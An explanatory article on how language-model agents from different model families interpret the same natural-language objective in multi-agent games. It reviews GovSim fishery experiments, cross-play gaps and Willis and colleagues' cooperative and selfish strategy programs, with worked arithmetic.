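# Mixed populations of language models given the same natural-language objective

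## What does it mean for models to interpret the same objective differently?

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program that produces text, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini) connected to software that turns its output into actions. People usually state the agent's goal in ordinary words in its prompt. This natural-language objective has no formula for success, so the agent acts on its interpretation of what the words require. Agents on different models may interpret the same words differently. A mixed population is a group of agents that run on two or more model families (a family is one developer's line of models, such as Claude or Qwen), while a single-model population runs on one. Mixed populations already exist outside the laboratory. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, mention coding software in which agents from several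 providers write code together.

An invented example shows how much reasonable interpretations of the same objective can differ. It uses the rules of GovSim, a simulation of shared resources that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five boats fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every boat takes as much as it likes, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each boat takes 10 tons from a full lake, the lake is full again the next month. Agents on four different models run four of the boats, all with the same instruction to act in the group's interest. In month five the fifth boat, which has no such instruction, takes 30 tons. The agents take 10 tons each, so 30 tons remain and month six starts with 60.

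The agents now interpret the group's interest differently. One takes it to mean restraint at all times, so it calculates that a 60-ton lake can spare 30 tons and catches a fifth of that, 6 tons. Another takes it to mean restraint only as long as the others show it, and responds by catching 30 tons. A third wants the largest total catch over the year, and since every ton left in a depleted lake becomes two, it catches nothing. The remaining agent wants equal shares, sees that one boat is 20 tons ahead, and tries to catch 26. Together they try to take 62 tons from a lake that holds 60, and the fishery collapses, although each agent could defend its catch as being for the group.

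All four agents caught 10 tons every month until month six, so nobody watching could have known that they interpreted the objective differently. Agreement alone would not have saved the lake's fish stock. Four copies of the retaliating agent would have wiped it out, but four copies of the agent that maximises the total would have restored it in a month, provided the fifth boat went back to 10 tons.

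Real models do interpret the same objective differently. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for a four-player game about contributions to a common pot, under labels such as "altruistic" and "prosocial". On average, the strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were closest to cooperating only if all three other players had just cooperated, while those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were closer to cooperating if at least one had.

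### What the wording leaves open

GovSim's real prompt is more specific than the invented instruction to "act in the group's interest", but it still leaves a good deal for an agent to interpret. Piatti and colleagues told every agent the growth rule and the price of fish, then gave it the goal to "optimize his income in the long run over many months". The income is the fisher's own, so the other fishers matter only as far as they affect it. The invented instruction doesn't make clear even whose interests count. The group could be the four agents, all five boats, or the people who will want fish in ten years. Willis and colleagues describe a more everyday case, in which many AI assistants, each working for one user, share an online service that slows down under heavy use. A user who asks for considerate behaviour has not said how much of their own speed they would give up for strangers.

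The length of the season also matters, and "many months" doesn't specify it. Suppose the season lasts twelve months. A crew that takes 50 tons every month ends with 600. A crew that does so for eleven months and then takes everything left in the lake ends with 650, so an agent that maximises the season's total should destroy the fishery in the last month. Similarly, in Willis and colleagues' 20-round common-pool game, the total is highest when everyone shows restraint until the last round and then takes all they can. Willis and colleagues also use a game in which constant cooperation is wasteful. A disaster occurs unless at least half the players contribute, and each contribution beyond that half loses the contributor a point and helps nobody. An agent that always contributes and an agent that maximises the total would act differently in the first round of that game.

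Hayler and colleagues use a small game in which an agent must decide how much risk to run and what to assume about its partner. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a score of 5. She can also switch on a light without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. Both want a high joint score, but Alice can't tell from that alone how likely Bob is to read the light as she does. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the experimenters added that its partner was an identical copy of itself, the figure fell to about 5%, although the payoffs and the goal were the same.

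Models may also differ on which rules they treat as binding. GovSim's agents talk after each month's catch, and they may agree on a cap of 10 tons per boat, although the prompt lets each of them take anything from 0 to 100. Such an agreement is cheap talk, the game theory term for messages that are non-binding and have no direct effect on payoffs. One agent may treat the cap as a rule, while another may treat it as a useful forecast of what the others will do, which it is free to ignore.

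### Four sources of different behaviour

Interpretation is only one reason agents with the same prompt act differently. They may have different dispositions, which are default tendencies, such as cooperating or avoiding loss, that persist when the wording changes. They may differ in competence, or how well they can do what they understand the goal to require. They may also hold different beliefs about their partners, and so choose differently even when they agree on the aim.

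A catch of 20 tons can illustrate all of these. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated and extended the GovSim experiments. When five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fished the lake, each ended with exactly 20 tons and the fish were gone after a month. Twenty tons is a fifth of the lake, which is what an agent would catch if it understood its task as dividing the fish fairly. The catch could also reflect a general tendency to take what is available. Or the agents may have wanted a high long-run income but failed to work out that 10 tons was the limit. Or each may have expected the other four to catch 20 tons, in which case it would gain nothing by holding back, because the 20 tons it left would grow to 40 and then be shared among five boats, 8 tons each.

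Curvo and colleagues reran the fishery simulation with one more sentence in the prompt, which said that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a stated amount. The GPT-4o-mini agents then sustained the stock for all twelve months and got a perfect score. Since the goal had not changed, the improvement probably came largely from greater competence. But the words "if everyone" may also have hinted at how an agent ought to behave, or at how the others would behave.

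Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the game, in which agents shared a house and had to clear away rubbish at a cost to themselves. The underlying arithmetic was the same, but most models that had ruined the lake, including GPT-4o-mini, kept the house habitable. Curvo and colleagues connect this with loss aversion, which would make it a disposition. However, their transcripts show that the agents in the house discussed a cleaning rota, an idea that never came up at the lake, so the household setting may instead have prompted a familiar solution.

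Asking the agents to explain their behaviour does not settle the matter either. In a group that also contained agents on DeepSeek-V3, a GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20 tons of fish and then explained, "I thought it might help me get ahead". It offered to take 10 the next month if everyone else did. The model gave this seemingly candid explanation only afterwards, in reply to a complaint, and its conditional offer could equally reflect beliefs about what the others would do. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their much simpler game, where failures could reflect either weak reasoning about the partner or not noticing that no shared code exists. Behaviour under a common prompt can show that two models differ, but to find out how, an experimenter has to vary one of the four sources while holding the others fixed. Piatti and colleagues made a start on this with separate test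 questions about the lake's arithmetic and about what the other fishers would do.

### From self-play to mixed populations

The basic test predates language-model agents and comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Researchers usually trained and tested game-playing programs in self-play, with the same program in every seat, as when a chess program plays against itself. (For language models, self-play means that all the agents run on the same model.) In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI Research showed that programs that do well in self-play can do badly with unfamiliar partners. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Programs from one standard method averaged 23.97 out of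 25 with the partner they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with programs from separate training runs of the same method. Hu and colleagues named this kind of pairing cross-play, and the drop in score is the cross-play gap.

The programs had learned different conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to act, and it works only if the others choose it too, as with driving on the left. Each program's convention worked with partners that shared it, but in Hanabi, one program used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

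To fix this, Hu and colleagues developed Other-Play, which trains each program with partners for whom the interchangeable parts of the game, such as the card colours, have been shuffled, so that arbitrary codes don't work. In a toy version, two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever, except that one particular lever gives only 0.9. Ordinary training settles on some 1-point lever, and two strangers who each pick one of those nine at random match one time in nine. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that both players can single out. In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32.

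The odd lever resembles what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out. In his well-known example, two friends lose each other in New York and must each guess where the other will wait. Such focal points depend on names and shared background, which Hu and colleagues deliberately left out. Language models have plenty of both, since everything in their world has a name. That should help them coordinate, but only if the same things stand out to the models. In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a lit lamp usually means "cat", while GPT-5.2 called "dog" the natural meaning.

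Cross-play became a standard test after 2020, but Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, point out that researchers have nearly always used one implementation of a method, trained several times from different random starting points. Independent teams would "interpret and implement the same specification" in their own ways. To test whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues built 22 variants of Other-Play that differed in details of the code, and dropped the 11 that played badly even with themselves. Among the rest, partners from different variants scored 4.85 on average in a cooperative game called Yokai, against 4.89 for partners from separate runs of the same variant. For this method, then, testing separate runs of one implementation seems good enough. The result may not carry over to language models, because all the variants pursued a numerical reward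 and none could interpret the goal in its own way.

Hanabi players also share a single score, which people and companies seldom do. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which individual gain harms the group. Willis and colleagues use a standard contribution game in which six players each keep a point or contribute it to a pot, which is doubled and split equally. Everyone ends with 2 points if all contribute and 1 point if nobody does. But each player gets back only a third of the point they contribute, so they always do better by keeping it.

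GovSim moved the social dilemma into natural language. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models from 2023 and 2024 on the fishery and on two equivalent scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, with identical instructions for every agent. Societies of GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for twelve months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most of the smaller models never did. Each society ran on one model, so these results compare whole societies. Piatti and colleagues include a single model in their formal definition of a simulation, and Curvo and colleagues state that the five agents used separate instances of the same model. One experiment varied the objective but kept GPT-4o for every agent. A newcomer with the goal of maximising its own profit without regard for the others joined four established agents, and survival fell from 53% to 33%.

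A contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 came nearer to a mixed population. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that 25 teams submitted agents for mixed-motive scenarios and that the best agents played with one another. However, the teams wrote only the software around the model, and every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters. The organisers chose a single model so that richer teams could not win by paying for a stronger one.

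Curvo and colleagues mixed model families in the fishery. Five DeepSeek-V3 agents on their own sustained the lake for the full twelve months, while five GPT-4o-mini agents sustained it for only one. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent also lasted the year. Groups of three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents did so in one run out of three, and when GPT-4o-mini agents were the majority, the lake collapsed almost immediately. The overfishing usually happened in the first month, before the agents could talk to each other. Once they could, the GPT-4o-mini agents reduced their catches. Because the two models performed so differently on their own, the mixed runs are better evidence of how many weak agents a group can tolerate than of how either model interpreted its instructions.

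## How can experiments with one model hide disagreement between models?

GPT-4o-mini did badly at the fishery even on its own. But two models can each do well alone and still do badly together, and experiments that run one model at a time can't show this. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, note that most studies of how groups of agents behave use the same model for every agent.

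### Two reliable models that fail together

Suppose two agents each sort half of a pile of invoices, with the instruction to put them "in order of date". The date could be the day the invoice was issued or the day it was paid. The sorted pile is usable only if both agents choose the same reading, and they can't consult each other. (The example and the derivation that follows are original arithmetic, not published results.)

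Agents from family A choose the issue date 90% of the time and the payment date 10% of the time, so two copies of A choose the same date with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Agents from family B choose the issue date 20% of the time and the payment date 80% of the time, so two copies of B match 68% of the time. An agent from A and an agent from B match with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%. The average self-play rate is 75%, so the cross-play gap is 49 percentage points.

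The same calculation works for any number of readings. Let a(s) be the probability that an agent from A chooses reading s, let b(s) be the same for B, and let Σ mean "add up over all readings". Because the agents choose independently, the match rates are:

- A with A: Σ a(s)²
- B with B: Σ b(s)²
- A with B: Σ a(s)b(s)

The cross-play gap is the average of the first two minus the third:

½ Σ a(s)² + ½ Σ b(s)² − Σ a(s)b(s) = ½ Σ (a(s) − b(s))²

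A sum of squares can't be negative, so in a pure matching game a mixed pair's match rate never exceeds the average of the two self-play rates. The gap is zero only if one family chooses each reading as often as the other does. The formula applies whether the families' choices differ because of disposition or competence.

Self-play rates alone don't reveal how large the gap is. If B had the opposite preference and chose the issue date 80% of the time, its self-play rate would be exactly the same:

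| Pair | B usually chooses the payment date | B usually chooses the issue date |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B with B | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| A with B | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Something similar happened in Hanabi, a far richer game. Hu and colleagues compared four training methods whose self-play averages all fell between 23.93 and 24.09 points out of 25. When they paired programs from separate training runs of the same method, the methods' averages ranged from 2.52 to 22.07.

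A small gap can occur even when models coordinate poorly. If two families both choose between the dates at random, every pairing matches half the time, so there is no gap. A positive gap can also occur when one family benefits from mixing, because a less consistent model can match a more consistent one more often than it matches a copy of itself. If A chose the issue date 60% of the time and B always did, two copies of A would match 52% of the time, but A and B would match 60% of the time.

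The term "self-play" also means different things for the two kinds of agent that Hayler and colleagues test. Text agents choose one move at a time, and self-play pairs two instances of the same model, as in the invoice example. Code agents write a program covering every role in the game, and self-play runs one program in all the roles. That program can score perfectly even if the model would write an incompatible one next time. Hayler and colleagues therefore also pair programs that the same model wrote on separate occasions, and the score from these pairings is the one that corresponds to Σ a(s)².

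Pooling several models' answers can hide a disagreement too. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, use a coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random from a sample chose the same option. If m(s) of the n players chose option s, the index is Σ m(s)(m(s) − 1) / n(n − 1). For 100 choices from A and 100 from B in the original invoice example, it comes to 0.50. That looks like two hundred agents tossing coins, when in fact pairs from the same family match about three times in four and mixed pairs about one time in four. Aharon and colleagues themselves warn that agents on different models may fail to coordinate even though each is competent, because different options stand out to them. (Measured games of this kind come later, under conventions.)

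### Why more runs of one model don't help

Interpretation variance is the spread of readings of one objective. It can come from differences between repeated runs of the same model and from differences between models. We can separate these two parts in the invoice example by scoring each choice as 1 for the issue date and 0 for the payment date. The variance within family A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the variance within family B is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which average 0.125. The family means are 0.9 and 0.2, each 0.35 from the midpoint, so the variance between families is 0.35², or 0.1225. Testing the families separately and looking only at how much each one's runs vary would miss this variance between families, which is almost half of the 0.2475 total.

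After ten runs of A, the standard error on its 90% figure is about 9.5 percentage points, and after a thousand runs it is below one point. The extra runs still give the experimenter no information about how B behaves.

The problem is worse if the aim is to learn about models in general. Suppose there is a large pool of families with the same two variances as above, and an experimenter picks F of them at random and runs each n times. The error variance of the estimated average is:

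between-family variance / F + within-family variance / (F × n)

Extra runs reduce only the second term. The standard error is 35 percentage points with a thousand runs of one family, but 16 points with only ten runs, one from each of ten families.

Counting pairs of runs instead of runs makes evidence look stronger than it is. Eight runs of one program form 28 pairs, but only the eight runs are independent. When Wolski and colleagues tested variants of Other-Play, three of the eight runs of one variant were noticeably weak. The usual scheme would have paired each weak run with every other run, but Wolski and colleagues used each run in only one pairing per implementation when they estimated the error.

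Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) applied the same variance split to real models in *Business Arena*, a benchmark from Alibaba. Each of 15 models ran a simulated export shop ten times. Differences between models accounted for 64.8% of the variation in final net worth, and differences between repeated runs of the same model accounted for the other 35.2%. As in the formula above, averaging over more runs shrinks only the within-model part. Pan and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the variance in ten-run averages reflects lasting differences between models, although every run used the same simulated market.

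Net worth depends heavily on competence, so 64.8% doesn't measure how much the models disagreed about the goal. But models with fairly similar results ran their shops quite differently. GPT-5.6 Sol sold 94% of its stock at an average margin of 39% and finished with about $169,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro sold 66% at a margin of 52% and finished with about $188,000.

Judgements of meaning are closer to interpretation. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that models from several providers gave to the same calls for qualities such as sentiment and integrity. On average, only 34.4% of the variance came from differences between the calls. Another 33.4% came from some providers' models scoring consistently higher than others, and the remaining 32.2% was specific to particular combinations of model and call. Differences between the calls accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment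 scores, but only 13% in integrity scores. The models apparently agreed fairly well on what a positive tone is, but much less on what integrity is.

The choice of model can matter far less on ordinary benchmarks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), differences between models account for only about 3% of the variance in agents' benchmark scores, and this holds whichever model is left out of the analysis. The total variance also includes differences between tasks and benchmarks, so models may still behave differently on any one task. Benchmarks also tend to specify what counts as success, which leaves models less to interpret.

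In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a comparison of reasoning systems, the effects of repeating a run account for only 0.6% of the variance across models. Another 26.7% is unexplained, and some of that could be randomness on individual questions. The between-model part can also be close to zero, as it was for Wolski and colleagues' variants of Other-Play. Experimenters therefore have no standard figure for correcting a single-model result.

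### The groups that single-model experiments leave out

There are 70 ways to make up a group of four agents from five model families, if the order of the seats doesn't matter. Only five of them use a single model:

| Make-up of the group | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| All four agents from one family | 5 |
| Three from one family, one from another | 20 |
| Two from each of two families | 10 |
| Two from one family, one from each of two others | 30 |
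| Four different families | 5 |

An experimenter who tests every family in self-play has therefore covered 7% of the possible groups. If each seat went to a random family, only one group in 125 would run on a single model. (These counts are again original arithmetic.)

Disagreement between models also does more harm in larger groups. If four agents sort the invoices and must all choose the same date, groups of only A succeed 66% of the time, groups of only B 41%, and groups with two of each about 4%.

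In this example, if the experimenters published how often each family chose each date, and not just how often its copies matched, anyone could calculate the results for mixed groups without running them. That works because the agents choose once and know nothing about their partners. In the cat-and-dog game, by contrast, GPT-5.2 changed its choices sharply when the prompt described its partner as an identical copy.

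When agents react to each other over several rounds, self-play may never reach the situations in which different models would disagree. In the invented fishery, five boats all run by the same model would probably have kept taking 10 tons each, whichever of the four models it was, so the results would have looked the same. This is one reason to test each strategy against every possible history of the other players' moves, as Willis and colleagues do.

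Roytburg and Ippolito measured how much the other models in a group can matter. They built a simulated social network whose agents wrote posts and commented on each other's. The agents ran on five open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Magistral-Small-2509, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-32B-0414 and Gemma 4 31B), and each had a persona taken from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They rotated the models among the personas, which let them separate the effect of the model from the effect of the persona. The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when it ran on Magistral-Small, with all other assignments unchanged.

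In networks with two models, an agent's own model explained 10.2% of the variance in comments per post, while its own model and its partner model together explained 27.8%. A single-model network can't produce either figure because all its agents use the same model.

With four models in the network, an agent's own model explained 31.7% of the variance, while the share explained by its persona fell from 8.6% to 5.6%. Roytburg and Ippolito take this as a sign that model effects grow as more models join. However, the comparison is confounded because the four-model networks had twice as many agents as the two-model ones and left out Gemma. The 10.2% figure for two models also depends heavily on which models are included. It drops to 2.3% without the runs that included GLM-4 and rises to 25.2% without those that included Magistral. Comments also measure how much attention an agent attracts, which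 is very different from how it understands its goal.

### When different readings help

The formula for the gap assumes that agents gain by choosing the same thing. When they gain by choosing different things, as when two agents must cover two jobs and each picks one, the sign of the gap reverses. With the same probabilities as in the invoice example, two copies of A would cover both jobs 18% of the time, two copies of B 32% of the time, and a mixed pair 74% of the time.

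The disaster game from Willis and colleagues is a less obvious case. It is a threshold game: with four players, all of them receive 2 points if at least two contribute. Each player who doesn't contribute also keeps 1 point, whatever the others do. The group's total depends on the number of contributors (the totals and the mixed groups below are original arithmetic from those rules):

| Contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
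|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total points | 4 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Suppose that all the agents are told to do what is best for the group. Agents from family C interpret this as always contributing. Agents from family D interpret it as avoiding wasteful contributions, assume that others will reach the threshold, and never contribute. Four C agents score 8 points in total and four D agents score 4, an average of 6. A group with two of each scores 10, the highest score possible, so the cross-play gap is minus 4. No agent scores lower in the mixed group than among its own copies, since each C agent still gets 2 points and each D agent gets 3 instead of 1.

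Copies of a single model would have trouble reaching 10. Without seat numbers or some other way to tell themselves apart, their best strategy is for each to contribute at random with the same probability. At the ideal probability, about 77%, they average roughly 8.6 points.

The proportions matter, however. If one agent comes from C and three from D, the C agent's contribution achieves nothing and the group totals 3 points, fewer than four agents from D would get. A developer who picked a model by its self-play score would use C for all four agents and get only 8 points.

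## Do different models do the same thing when told to be collective or selfish?

Families C and D in the threshold game are invented, but real models also differ in how they interpret an instruction to serve the group. Willis and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini the same one-word attitudes and compared the strategies each model wrote.

### From one word to a program

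Willis and colleagues used four words for an attitude they label Collective ("altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial") and four for one they label Selfish ("individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish"). Each prompt contained the exact rules and payoffs of one of three games and asked for, for example, a benevolent strategy, without defining "benevolent". The games were the contribution game with a doubled pot (public goods), the disaster game (collective risk) and the common pool game, whose players harvest a resource that regrows. Cooperating means contributing or, in the common pool game, taking less. Players can't communicate, and after each round they see only how many of their opponents cooperated.

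The model described its strategy in ordinary language and then turned the description into a program, which made all the moves. Willis and colleagues collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game. The rules were exact, so the attitude word was the vaguest part of the prompt, which makes this a fairly clean test of how models interpret that word. The results also depend somewhat on competence, because a model can misjudge a strategy or code it badly.

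Willis and colleagues compared the programs by giving each one a behavioural fingerprint, which records how often the program cooperates after each possible history in a game with four players and seven rounds. A history is the number of the program's opponents that cooperated in each earlier round. That number can be zero, one, two or three, so there is one possible history before the first round, four before the second, 16 before the third, and so on up to 4,096 before the seventh, for a total of 5,461.

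The separation between two sets of programs is the distance between their average fingerprints, divided by the typical spread within each set. A separation of 2 means the averages are two spreads apart. The same difference in behaviour gives a larger separation when the programs within each set are more alike.

### How the models interpreted the words

Under the Collective words, the programs cooperated at these average rates:

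| Game | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| Collective risk | 79% | 70% | 91% |
| Common pool | 51% | 33% | 67% |

If every history counts equally, a program that cooperates whenever at least one opponent has just cooperated would score 75%, and one that cooperates only when all three have would score 25% (original arithmetic). By comparison, Gemini's 39% in the public goods game looks strict.

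However, Gemini's low rates may reflect defection in the last round as much as strictness. Three quarters of the histories lead into that round, and in the public goods and common pool games, only Gemini's Collective programs had a strong tendency to defect in it. Defecting in the last round raises the group's total in the common pool game, as in the last month of the fishing season, but lowers it in the public goods game, because the pot doubles each contribution. A Gemini program could be generous for six rounds and still have a low average.

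A higher rate isn't always better for the group either. GPT's 91% in the collective risk game includes many contributions beyond the half that the group needs.

The Selfish programs generally cooperated less than the Collective ones, and nearly all of them defected in the last round. Of the three models, Gemini wrote the most cooperative Selfish programs and the least cooperative Collective ones, so attitude made the least difference to its programs. Its Selfish programs were also far more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round. In the common pool, Claude's Selfish programs cooperated more than its Collective ones in later rounds. Willis and colleagues suggest this was because the Selfish programs had taken so much earlier that the stock needed to recover.

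For the public goods game, Willis and colleagues publish the program closest to the average for each model and attitude, which shows what "selfish" meant in practice. Against three opponents who always contribute, a player gets 2.5 points a round by keeping its point and 2 by contributing, so a player who cared only about points would never contribute. Yet over 20 rounds against these opponents, the Selfish GPT program contributes in 17 rounds, the Gemini one in nearly 18 on average and the Claude one in eight or nine (worked out from the published code). All three programs start by defecting and later respond to cooperation by cooperating. Against three opponents who never contribute, none of them contributes.

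The words within each attitude were not interchangeable. For each word, this table gives the separation between its programs and those written under the opposite attitude in the public goods game:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| altruistic | 3.09 | 1.72 | 2.72 |
| benevolent | 2.58 | 1.27 | 2.21 |
| prosocial | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.25 |
| collective | 1.66 | 0.60 | 1.49 |
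| individualistic | 1.65 | 0.77 | 1.59 |
| opportunistic | 1.89 | 0.81 | 1.36 |
| self-interested | 1.65 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| selfish | 1.82 | 0.82 | 2.01 |

The Collective words had largely similar meanings across the models. "Altruistic" was furthest from selfishness for all three, "benevolent" and "prosocial" meant almost the same thing, and "collective" was the mildest. The Selfish words varied more between models. "Opportunistic" was the Selfish word furthest from the Collective programs for Claude but nearest for GPT, and the same was true in the collective risk game. For Gemini, the four Selfish words hardly differed in the public goods game.

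Almost every word produced programs closer to those for its own attitude than to those for the opposite one. The exception was "collective" in the common pool game, where all three models wrote programs closer to the Selfish set than to those written under the other Collective words. The difference was tiny for GPT (0.83 against 0.88) but substantial for Claude (0.47 against 0.75). Perhaps the models took "collective" to mean enforcing a shared limit, in which case a program would retaliate against overuse and look selfish after many of the histories. Asking the same model for a "collective" agent rather than an "altruistic" one may produce quite different behaviour.

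### One free rider and three cooperators

We can use the lenient and strict rules to work out how such differences would affect a mixed group. Suppose four players play a public goods game in which one never contributes and the other three contribute in the first round. After that, lenient players continue if at least one opponent contributed in the previous round, which is close to what Claude and GPT do. Strict players continue only if all three opponents contributed, which is closer to what Gemini does.

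| Lenient players | Strict players | Contributors left | Group's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Any strict player stops contributing in round two because of the free rider. Two lenient players can keep each other contributing after that, but a single lenient player contributes alone for one round and then stops because nobody else did. Replacing one of three lenient players with a strict one lowers the group's score by one point per round, and replacing a second lowers it by two more points per round.

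The strict players' behavior is reasonable, because when only two players contribute, each earns 1 point a round, no more than if nobody contributed. The two who keep their points earn 2 each. Without a free rider, every combination of lenient and strict players would contribute in every round.

These strategies are idealised, and the result depends on the exact threshold. Gemini's published Collective program continues if two of its three opponents contributed, so with one free rider, any combination of the three models' published programs keeps contributing. With two free riders, two copies of the GPT program still contribute to the end, since each needs only one other contributor. But if a Gemini program replaces one of them, it stops in round two and the GPT program stops in round three. The Gemini program later contributes again at random, but the GPT program doesn't resume, because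 once it has stopped it needs two other contributors and only the Gemini program could be one.

### Groups of one model

Willis and colleagues also measured how well each model's programs did in self-play as the mix of Collective and Selfish programs varied. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best when many of the programs were Selfish, particularly in the public goods game, even though its Collective programs cooperated less than any other model's. The researchers attribute this robustness largely to its Selfish programs' tendency to cooperate in the first round.

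A February 2026 version of the study tested six models in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and replaced the Selfish wording with "exploitative". In the public goods game, groups of exploitative Claude Haiku 4.5 programs got the lowest possible score, while groups of exploitative DeepSeek R1 programs still did well. In the common pool, only Claude reached the maximum at every group size, and only when all its programs were Collective.

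GPT-5 Mini failed badly in the collective risk game in groups of 16 or more. Some of its programs assumed a schedule, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, and punished anyone who didn't follow it. The prompt had ruled out such schedules, and the other programs had no way of knowing about them. Even when the same model wrote every program, the programs didn't necessarily share a plan.

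The February results also suggest that a model family's response to an instruction may change between releases. In that version, Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the two models whose Collective and Exploitative programs differed most, and GPT-5 Mini separated the attitudes poorly. In the later version, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite separated them least in the public goods game, and GPT-5.4 Mini separated them clearly. Willis and colleagues changed the wording and the set of histories as well as the models, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

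### Mixed populations in which users imitate success

The study's mixed-family experiment simulates users who switch between assistants. Each user starts with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. Groups are drawn from the whole population, so programs from different models play together. Users then tend to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. Occasional random changes keep all the options available.

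The outcome depended heavily on the size of the groups. Willis and colleagues express it as welfare efficiency, which is 0% for the worst possible total and 100% for the best. In the public goods game, populations that played in groups of four reached 65%, and those that played in groups of 64 reached only 4%. The results barely changed when each user played 16 games between rounds of copying instead of four:

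| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 63% | 4% | 40% | 10% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 19% | 9% |
| Common pool | 90% | 14% | 54% | 20% |

The 23% efficiency for large groups in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% they would get if nobody contributed (original arithmetic), so these populations gained nothing from cooperation. The worst total for 64 players comes from 31 contributions, one too few to prevent the disaster.

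The incentive is part of the explanation. With a doubled pot, a contributor gets back half a point for each point contributed in a group of four, but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of Collective programs, which then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half of all users chose the Collective attitude, about one in 16 groups of four would be entirely Collective, and practically no groups of 64 would be.

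The label "selfish" did not reliably predict a bad outcome. When users responded more strongly to differences in payoff, 87% of those playing the common pool game in groups of four ended up with Selfish Gemini programs, and the population still reached 94% efficiency. In groups of 64 in the public goods game, Selfish GPT programs took over instead, and efficiency fell to 1%. A population in which most users ask for selfishness can therefore do well or very badly, depending on the game, the group size and which model is given the instruction.

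The winning model also depends on its competitors. In the February version, Exploitative Claude Haiku 4.5 won all 100 public goods simulations at both group sizes. In the later version, which included the same Claude model, Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini had 66% of the users in groups of 64 and Selfish Claude had 6%.

These simulations don't isolate the effect of mixing models, since the mix of attitudes changes at the same time. Willis and colleagues list other limits in the February version. The games allow only two actions and have a known length, the programs can't communicate, and the simulated users have no brand loyalty and pay nothing to switch. They also concede that the differences "may partly reflect interpretation differences rather than strategic capability", because the attitudes were undefined. Such interpretation differences would be useful to anyone studying how models interpret an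 objective.

### The 2025 predecessor

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), used a simpler game and studied each model separately. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of this two-player game, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The researchers collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and prompt style. ChatGPT-4o wrote the code for all of them, so differences in coding skill couldn't account for differences between the models.

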